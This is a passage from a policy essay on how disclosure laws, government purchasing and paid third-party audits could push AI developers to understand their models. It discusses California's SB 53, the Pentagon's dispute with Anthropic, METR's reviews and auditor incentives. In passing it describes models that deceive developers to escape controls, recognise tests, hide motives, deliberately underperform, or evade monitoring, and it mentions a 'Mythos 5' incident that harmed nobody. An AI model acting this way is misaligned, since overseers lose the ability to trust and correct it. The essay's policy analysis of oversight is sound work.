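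Investors therefore learn more from the filings about the size of the damage than about its cause. Many early filings did not even give the size, because companies reported incidents before deciding whether they were material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to put such reports under a different heading so that investors would not confuse them with reports of material incidents. Companies can rarely find out within four business days how an attacker got in, and the rule requires them to amend the report later only to add required information that was missing, not to explain the cause in full.

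The SEC's case against SolarWinds shows how disclosure rules can affect what companies write down. In December 2020 the company, which makes network management software, revealed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors about its security. The complaint relied heavily on internal warnings, including a presentation in which an engineer called the remote access system "not very secure".

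In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about how SolarWinds had reported the attack. The claim that a security statement on the company's website was false survived, but the SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025. That claim rested on the gap between what the company told the public and what its employees told one another. A company can close that gap by improving its security or making more modest public claims. It can also ask its engineers for fewer candid assessments, and investors would not see the difference.

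### What AI developers must reveal

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law to require safety disclosures from the largest AI developers. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise the assessments they carried out under the framework and say how much outsiders were involved. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

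The law requires developers to have a method for assessing risk but lets them choose the method, and it does not mention interpretability. A company that promises only behavioural tests in its framework complies by running them. If it promises to examine activations, it takes on a duty that its competitors do not have. Compliance therefore depends heavily on how a framework is worded. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them for that model.

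Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer that does not look for such deception is unlikely to discover it, so the 15-day deadline may never take effect. The July incident would probably not have counted, because Mythos 5 harmed nobody and targeted outsiders rather than its developer's controls.

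New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act largely replaced these duties with California's. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and created an office to oversee developers. Like California's law, the act does not require developers to study a model's internals.

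The European Union's AI Act does impose a duty to investigate. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. The code calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour as well as tests for known dangers. That comes closer than either state law to requiring developers to look for things they do not already suspect.

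The code also allows evaluators access to a model's internals where appropriate, but it does not require developers to explain the findings. As interpretability improves, "state of the art" could come to include it. For now, a developer could reasonably argue that a method that often produces false descriptions is not yet part of any accepted standard.

In his April 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei suggested that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly. He thought it was too early for governments to make companies examine their models' internals, because nobody could say what such a law should require.

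| Law or proposal | Must the firm investigate? | Who receives the results? | Are internals covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | As its own framework promises | The public, in summary; the state, for incidents | No |
| RAISE Act | Much as in California | The public, in summary; a state office, for incidents | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, using state-of-the-art methods | The EU's AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | Access where appropriate |
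| Amodei's proposal | No | The public | Yes, if the firm studies them |

Amodei's proposal would cost little and would make it harder for a company to imply that it understands its models when it has barely examined them. It might still discourage some research, because a firm that had to reveal it had looked could no longer hide a bad result by staying silent. In the earlier example based on Polinsky and Shavell's model, losing that option reduces the value of looking from about 0.098 to 0.04, the same drop that mandatory disclosure causes. The proposal would encourage research only if customers or regulators treated developers that had not looked as worse than average.

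### Making a disclosure worth reading

A law that aims to increase understanding must start with a duty to investigate. It could require AI developers to answer certain questions before release, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, but let them choose the method. "We could not determine this" would be an acceptable answer if the developer described what it had tried. The law would then not penalise developers for the limits of current science, and they would gain nothing by avoiding the question.

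Comparable disclosures would make publicity more useful, as they did for spam. Developers already describe their audits at length, but their tests and the details they report differ. They could all publish, for example, how often their auditors find faults that someone else has deliberately planted in a model, as in Anthropic's auditing games. A customer could understand a success rate of 15 per cent without knowing anything about activations. The planted faults would have to be equally hard to find for every developer, and someone other than the developer would have to choose them.

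The report also needs to reach someone who can act on it. Home Depot's customers kept shopping there after learning of a huge breach, whereas laws that involved a regulator had about twice the effect of basic notification in Kesari's study. A regulator is even more important for AI because the people at risk may not be customers. The regulator needs staff who can interpret the findings and the authority to ask further questions or delay a release. If it can only file the reports, developers will soon learn that they can write very little.

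Finally, developers need some protection for what they report. A 2022 American law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure could serve as a template. It bars people from using a company's required incident report as evidence in a lawsuit, but the company remains liable for the attack, and claimants can still obtain records it would have kept anyway. An AI law could protect reports of faults in the same way if the developer reports promptly and acts on what it finds. A developer that knew of a fault and released the model unchanged would lose the protection. Anyone later hurt could still use other evidence to prove the harm.

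## Can government purchasing create the demand?

A government can ask a developer for more than most private customers can. It can hire specialists with security clearances to examine confidential evidence, and it has reason to care about people outside the sale whom a faulty model might hurt, because many of them are its citizens. If it makes good evidence a condition of sale, the developer's other customers also get a better-understood model, since studying a model costs the same however many customers use it.

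Purchasing rules have worked well for simpler product qualities. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard for low power use while idle, and manufacturers soon built the feature into most of their machines. The feature cost them little to add, and anyone with a power meter could check it.

### When a developer would comply

In the earlier Gordon-Loeb example, a developer spends $21.6 million on understanding its model, although the best amount for society is $90 million. Spending $90 million would leave the developer $46.8 million worse off, after counting the fall in its own expected losses. Suppose a government says it will buy only from developers that spend the full $90 million. A developer that secretly spends less loses the sale only if officials find out and then refuse to buy. It will therefore comply if:

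e × v × G > $46.8 million

Here G is the developer's profit on government sales, v is the chance that officials detect a false claim, and e is the chance that they then enforce the rule instead of buying the product anyway.

| Buyer | e | v | G ($ million) | e × v × G | Does the developer comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, strict and careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 100 | 81 | Yes |
| Often makes exceptions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 100 | 45 | No |
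| Rarely checks | 0.9 | 0.4 | 100 | 36 | No |
| Buys half as much | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50 | 40.5 | No |

The large, strict and careful buyer doesn't have to pay a higher price, because the developer would rather spend the money than lose the sale. Other people's expected losses then fall by $194.6 million. The US government has tried to improve computer security in roughly this way three times, and each attempt ran into at least one of the problems in the table.

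### Paying for proof in the 1980s

In 1983 the Pentagon published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for rating the security of computer systems. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) lists the classes, which run from D, for systems that qualified for no higher class, to A1. A C2 system needed individual logins and a record of what each user did. A1 required the same security features as B3, the class below it, but the vendor also had to specify the design mathematically and show that it obeyed the security policy. A customer who paid more for A1 than for B3 was therefore paying to have the same features better understood, which makes the Orange Book an unusually close precedent for AI.

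Government evaluators rated the products for free. In 1987 a national policy gave agencies five years to bring shared systems that handled classified or sensitive information up to the C2 rating, under the slogan "C2 by 92".

Vendors mostly built products for the lower levels. Several added the logins and records that C2 required, and these later became common in ordinary systems. Very few products reached A1. Digital Equipment, then one of the largest computer makers, spent much of the 1980s on a system intended for A1, tested it with customers, and cancelled it in 1990 because it expected too few sales.

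Steven Lipner managed that project. His history of the scheme, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), describes the evaluations as time-consuming and costly for commercial vendors. It also notes the scheme's heavy emphasis on mandatory controls, which can stop a user from copying a secret file into an unclassified one even if the user wants to. The armed forces needed such controls, but few businesses did.

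The delays gave agencies a good reason to ignore the ratings. Windows NT 4.0 was released in 1996 but did not receive its C2 rating until December 1999, less than three months before Windows 2000 went on sale. An agency that waited for the rating would have bought software that was about to be replaced. Many agencies bought unrated systems instead, and vendors learned that they could sell to the government without a rating.

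Other customers could have used the ratings, since the government had already paid the evaluators. But the National Research Council found that computer makers, managers, auditors and users varied widely in how well they knew the Orange Book, which expressed its concepts in language they didn't normally use. Businesses and households were also buying a growing share of all computers, so the government's preferences mattered less to vendors each year. Under the scheme that replaced the Orange Book, vendors paid private laboratories for the evaluations, which created other problems.

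### A signature for secure software

The attack through SolarWinds' software updates reached nine federal agencies, and President Biden responded with an executive order in May 2021. From 2024, agencies had to obtain an attestation before using certain software. This was a firm's own signed statement that it met security requirements, such as protecting the computers on which it built its software and checking the code for vulnerabilities. A firm that couldn't sign could submit a plan for meeting the requirements, and the agency could ask for more time.

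Lipner now directs SAFECode, a software industry group. Lipner says in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group did not find the form especially burdensome, because any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements. Its main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in the federal framework behind it. This suggests that careful companies could sign without changing anything. Agencies did not routinely check the statements, so careless companies could also sign.

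In January 2025, Biden ordered officials to start verifying attestations and to write the requirement into federal purchasing regulations. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), the Trump administration withdrew the plan for new regulations, and many companies took this as a sign that it disliked the whole scheme.

On 23 January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued memorandum M-26-05, which cancelled the requirement. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes the memorandum's description of the attestations as "unproven and burdensome". OMB also objected that the attestations kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and did not account for threats from insecure hardware. Agencies can still choose to use the form.

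"Unproven" is fair, because nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether companies became more secure after signing. But officials could have found out by inspecting a random sample of the companies, and the requirement lasted less than two years. The new approach also loses much of the advantage of having one large buyer. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that it will create more uncertainty for software companies. If each agency asks for different evidence, a company has to prepare a separate set for each one, for a smaller sale each time.

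### Contractors who marked their own work

Since the end of 2017, defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet a standard with 110 security requirements. At first they only had to promise this in their contracts. From late 2020, many also had to give the Pentagon a score. It starts at 110, loses one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, and can fall as low as −203.

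Audits by the Pentagon's inspector general between 2018 and 2023 repeatedly found contractors that had not taken basic precautions, such as using strong passwords and multi-factor authentication. Contractors' self-assessments could also be badly wrong. In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP gave itself a security score of 104, but in July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the score at −142. The company corrected its score in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

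The government brought that case under the False Claims Act, which can make a company that knowingly deceives the government pay three times the government's resulting losses, plus penalties. The act treats deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth as knowledge, so a contractor can't protect itself by refusing to check. This is a much better rule for encouraging developers to understand their models than one that punishes them only for hiding faults they have found. However, the consultant's finding made MORSECORP's false score much easier to prove, and a contractor that never hired a consultant might have escaped liability.

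Employees can help close that gap, because the act lets them sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. The rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a case brought by its former head of cybersecurity. But penalties can be small for the largest contractors. Raytheon and a company that had bought part of its business paid $8.4 million in 2025, about an hour of sales for Raytheon's parent company.

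In 2019 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a plan to have outsiders check contractors. After years of revision, its first phase began in November 2025 with more self-assessments. Outside certification was due to follow in November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July 2026, arguing that the cost of compliance was driving innovative companies out of defence work (Department of War, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). A companion memorandum also directed officials to remove the requirement from existing contracts, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026).

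Cost is a serious objection. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites Small Business Administration estimates of about $593,800 for a small firm with outside certification and $388,600 with self-assessment. Outside certification therefore accounts for about a third of the total, and most of the rest is the cost of meeting a standard that would apply without it. A shortage of assessors made certification slower and more expensive. Host (2026) reports in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that there were only around 100 assessors, when experts thought the Pentagon needed thousands.

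More than half of the respondents to the Pentagon's request for comments supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many of them would have had to pay for certification. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so also has an interest in the outcome, replied that the Pentagon had already tried self-assessment and that it had failed. Two surveys described in Kovacs's *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (2026) support that view, though the companies that published them sell compliance services.

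By late October the Pentagon's task force had outlined some short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). In the meantime the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and a few inspections by its own staff. False statements can still lead to lawsuits, as Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* warns.

The Pentagon had more power over these contractors than over Microsoft, because many of them have few other customers, but that did not make it stricter. A buyer that provides most of a supplier's income often depends on the supplier in return, and the Pentagon gave way when it feared losing companies it needed. In the formula, G can be high while e is low. Officials would find it easier to stick to a rule for AI if it applied before agencies relied on a particular model, and if the checks took weeks instead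 of years.

### How much do governments buy?

Governments account for only a small part of the leading AI developers' sales. There appears to be no public breakdown, but the best-known contract allows a rough estimate. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) mentions the $200 million contract that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon could spend at most that much over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic's sales were then running at about $4 billion a year, so the contract could have provided about 2.5 per cent of its sales.

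Anthropic has since grown much larger, and reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At $25 million a quarter, the same contract would have provided about 0.15 per cent of that revenue. Even if the Pentagon had spent the whole $200 million in that quarter, it would have provided 1.2 per cent.

These figures leave out civilian agencies, foreign governments, and sales through cloud companies and other contractors. But in August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered their products to federal agencies for $1, so direct civilian sales probably added little at first. A reasonable guess is that governments provide no more than a few per cent of a leading developer's revenue. If half of a $100 million contract is profit, G is $50 million, and the developer in the example would comply only if the chance of being caught and refused was at least 94 per cent. The government could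 make up the difference by paying for the work directly.

Government decisions can affect private sales too. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases. A government's approval might also help a developer win business from banks and hospitals, which would be worth far more than the government contract itself.

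### What governments ask about a model's internals

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes that federal agencies prefer more interpretable AI, especially for high-stakes uses. When comparing bids, officials would count a poor understanding of a system's internals as a cost. Suppose one developer offers an opaque system for $10 million and another offers a better-understood one for $11 million. If officials expect unexplained faults to cost $3 million with the first and $1.5 million with the second, the totals are $13 million and $12.5 million, so they would choose the better-understood system.

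A reliable figure for the faults is hard to find. The Federation accepts that agencies would need to rank developers' interpretability efforts and that this is hard at present. Ranking efforts could also reward the wrong thing, because a developer with a large research team and impressive tools may still understand its best model poorly. The proposal would be more useful if agencies could score what developers had found out.

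American purchasing rules don't go nearly that far. In April 2025, OMB told agencies to test AI before using it for decisions with serious consequences, and to write contracts that let them keep monitoring it. An executive order that July requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It also instructs officials to avoid, "where practicable", requiring developers to disclose model weights. Under guidance issued in December 2025, developers must provide documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and test results. Agencies can ask for further details, but the guidance does not require evidence from inside the model.

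The European Union offers public bodies voluntary model contract clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025. One clause requires the supplier to help explain individual decisions, including the main reasons for a result and what change in the input would have altered it. Such an explanation could be very useful to someone refused a benefit. But a supplier can often produce it by changing the input and running the system again, without examining the model's activations. This method would be unlikely to uncover a hidden aim in the model.

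### A buyer that wanted fewer restrictions

Government purchasing can also push developers to drop precautions. The Pentagon had used Claude since March 2025 under terms that restricted its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's court petition. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused the day before.

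President Trump then ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and his department soon ordered the company's products removed within 180 days (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). The restrictions also cover defence contractors that use Claude for Pentagon work.

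The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. An elected government can reasonably object to a supplier deciding which lawful military operations the government may carry out. By Anthropic's account, the Pentagon later also argued that the company could modify each new version of Claude before supplying it. Anthropic answers that it cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once it is running on classified systems. The company says it kept the two restrictions because Claude is not safe enough for lethal autonomous warfare and because the law on mass surveillance is out of date.

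Two courts have reached different conclusions because the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic rest on separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk.

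Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The technology trade association CCIA argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens the meaning of a supply-chain risk and creates uncertainty for every contractor.

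Anthropic's position on weapons rested on a judgement about what its model could safely do. A developer that expects to lose contracts by admitting its model's limits has a reason not to look for them, or not to mention them. However, the Pentagon's concern about new versions is a good reason for a buyer to want white-box access. The buyer's specialists could compare each version's weights, activations and behaviour with those of the previous version. They might notice a large change, although current methods could not rule out a well-hidden one.

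### What a contract could require now

A contract that required a developer to explain how its model reaches decisions would probably do harm. No developer can honestly promise that today, so careful developers would refuse to sign, leaving the business to careless ones. The government might eventually penalize those developers under the False Claims Act, but it would already be using their models.

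Agencies can ask for what developers are able to deliver. A contract could require a developer to give government specialists white-box access, announce model changes in advance, and keep training records for several years. Missing records made the July incident with Mythos 5 harder to explain, and keeping such records requires no advance in interpretability. For narrow dangers, an agency could also require a monitor that reads activations and catches a stated share of harmful requests. Google DeepMind's linear probes suggest this is sometimes possible, and officials could test the monitor on requests the developer had never seen.

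A contract could also test whether a developer can find hidden motives in models. In Anthropic's recent game, the success rate was at best 15 per cent with the newest tool and under 3 per cent without it. Even at such low rates, a test could separate stronger teams from weaker ones. An agency could give a team 20 altered models, each with a different motive, and require at least two correct answers. If attempts succeed independently, a team with a 15 per cent success rate would pass 82 per cent of the time, and one with a 3 per cent rate would pass 12 per cent of the time. The agency could raise the pass mark as methods improved. A pass would be evidence that the developer is skilled at investigating models, but it wouldn't prove that the model on sale was free of hidden motives.

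Agencies may lack the expert staff needed to set such an examination. In February 2026, only three of the Pentagon's ten authorised posts for responsible AI were filled, according to a government audit reported by Bot Mutiny. Several governments could share the staff and accept one another's results. This would also make passing more valuable, since a developer that failed would lose sales to all of those governments.

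## Who should check the models, and who should pay the checker?

The Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book in the late 1990s, left security testing to private laboratories, which vendors choose and pay. AI developers are starting to hire outside auditors on similar terms.

### Why a hired checker goes easy

An auditor can be lenient without being dishonest. Suppose five competent laboratories would find a certain fault with probabilities of 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 per cent. A buyer who picked a laboratory at random would have a 50 per cent chance of learning about the fault. A vendor that wants a certificate and knows how strict each laboratory is will pick the one with a 20 per cent chance of finding it. The stricter laboratories lose business and have to relax their standards or close.

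An auditor that has already found a fault may also be tempted to leave it out of the report. It gains by keeping quiet if:

d × V > q × R

Here V is the future profit the auditor expects from the client, d is how far reporting the fault would lower its chance of keeping the client, q is the chance that someone exposes the omission, and R is what exposure would cost the auditor. Suppose V is $1 million, d is 0.5, q is 5 per cent and R is $4 million. Reporting the fault costs the auditor $500,000 on average and hiding it costs $200,000, so the auditor hides it. If someone other than the client assigned the auditors, d would be zero. If an inspector repeated a fifth of all audits and caught every omission, hiding the fault would cost at least $800,000 on average. With either change, the auditor would lose less by reporting the fault than by hiding it.

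Reputation raises R, but it may not be enough. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen also had thousands of other clients, which it lost after Enron collapsed. But the Houston partners handling the account depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did.

### Laboratories and privacy seals

Anderson and Moore thought the Common Criteria encouraged vendors to shop around for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions. National agencies license the laboratories, which limits how lax they can be. But in 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Anderson showed that criminals could record customers' PINs by tapping two models of card terminal widely used in British shops, one of them with a bent paper clip. The banks' trade body had said such terminals were evaluated under the Common Criteria,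 but would not release the evaluation reports.

Vendors could often choose the security requirements their software was tested against, as well as the laboratory that tested it. Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate in 2002 against a set of requirements that assumed its users were not hostile. The certificate could be accurate and still give a company little information about the risk of connecting the software to the internet. American officials later insisted on requirements they had approved, though vendors still chose the laboratory.

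These cases show how leniency can happen, but not how common it is. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* comes closer to measuring that. It compares websites that bought privacy seals from a company called TRUSTe with other popular sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested whether sites distributed spyware or sent spam to people who signed up. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 per cent of the sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it less if it had the seal.

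Edelman's explanation is that dubious sites had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did too little to keep them out. The comparison is not entirely fair to TRUSTe, because it certified privacy practices, and a site could follow its privacy policy and still distribute unpleasant software. A certificate evidently can be worth something even when the client pays for it. Websites also paid for a rival seal, BBBOnline, which had stricter requirements, and sites with that seal were slightly more trustworthy than average. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised.

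### An experiment with factories

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution control. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its most polluting plants to hire outside auditors since 1996. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test a different system and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

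Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. The old system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers then visited some of the plants, also chosen at random, to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives,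 not from the researchers picking more honest auditors.

Pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd if emissions followed a bell curve. The most polluting plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for them. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its audits.

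The researchers changed several things at once, so they could not say how much each contributed. A regulator that copied only the common pool might see a much smaller benefit. AI audits also lack an equivalent of the repeat measurement. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney a week later and compare the reading with the auditor's, but nobody has such a reading for whether a language model has a hidden aim.

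### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the most detailed plan for auditing AI developers. They want auditors to examine whole companies, because a favourable report on a developer's best-known model could miss a riskier one that only its staff use. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. The cost figures in the paper are their own loose estimates.

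| Level | Access | Cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of sending inputs to several versions of a model, plus limited company documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Anything the company conceals; practice that differs from the documents |
| AAL-2 | Months of partial access to internals, samples of training records, and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
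| AAL-3 | Several years of full white-box access, with authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the auditors' own monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous access, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. Audits include extensive interpretability research only at AAL-3 and above, although AAL-2 auditors would use some access to internals to look for models that deliberately underperform. Auditors working at the levels recommended now would therefore learn much more about whether a developer follows its own procedures than about why its model behaves as it does.

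The proposed independence rules resemble those for accountants. A lead auditor could not own shares in the developer, auditing firms would keep audits separate from consulting, and people moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before working on an audit. An auditing firm should also avoid depending heavily on one client. In other industries, the usual limit for one client is 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees, which would be difficult to apply to AI auditing. A firm that audited six large AI developers for equal fees, and did nothing else, would get about 17 per cent of its income from each.

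They think that letting companies choose and pay their own auditors risks the "rubber stamping" seen in finance before the 2008 crisis, and they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. Insurers, customers in high-risk industries, a pool run by a regulator or a levy on the whole industry could pay instead. They don't choose among these options because there is little evidence on how well each works, but at AAL-3 they would require somebody other than the developer to pay.

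Audits should be easier to fund than to staff. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, so a levy of 0.01 per cent would raise $6.8 million, probably enough for one of the most intensive audits in the table. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time outside the companies on evaluating the safety of leading models. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do these evaluations, and they would benefit if developers had to buy more of them.

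### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, recently reviewed Anthropic's safety claims under two sets of terms. Anthropic made the claims in its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. One was that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment.

As part of its case, Anthropic argues that severe and pervasive misalignment it did not know about was "very unlikely". It gives four arguments for this, two of which support only "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can make a strong case if they would fail for different reasons. If each had a 30 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and those chances were independent, the chance of all four doing so would be less than 1 per cent. But if all four relied on tests that the model could recognise, that chance could be close to 30 per cent. Anthropic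 acknowledges as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

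The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Withholding such examples can be reasonable, since they may show people or models how to avoid being caught. But without outside reviewers, people who read only the public version would not have found out that they were too optimistic about the monitoring.

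Anthropic could have vetoed this review or removed any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic removed nothing, and that its comments led to minor changes but didn't alter their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, though a reviewer who knows about a veto may write more cautiously from the start.

The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people received company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same use of internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the METR team's published risk analysis.

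Anthropic can still redact confidential information, and it did so heavily in the first results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which kinds of evidence were missing. The deeper access gave METR a better view of the company, but readers had to take more of its findings on trust.

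The critic SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company socially, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that some of those employees also use. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties this close might have to withdraw from an audit.

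METR's record is better than that argument would predict. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator trying only to please Anthropic would be very unlikely to have published either finding.

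Gyges's argument about power is stronger. METR has traditionally relied on donations and not charged developers for evaluations, but it still needs access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators in this position may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead developers to withdraw access. In the formula above, V can be large even when the fee is zero. Donations remove the need for fees, but only a law or a contract that the developer cannot easily end would secure access.

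### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

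The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. Both accounts may be partly right, since an employee can break a company's reasonable rules about secrets while trying to give an evaluator an honest answer. Whatever the facts, many other employees will now check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question, and some won't answer.

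Existing law gives limited protection to employees who talk to outside evaluators. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients. An audit contract could close much of this gap by specifying which subjects employees may discuss with evaluators without asking permission, providing a secure channel, and barring the developer from punishing anyone who uses it in good faith. The developer could still protect information such as customers' data and the model's weights.

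### Six companies and a December deadline

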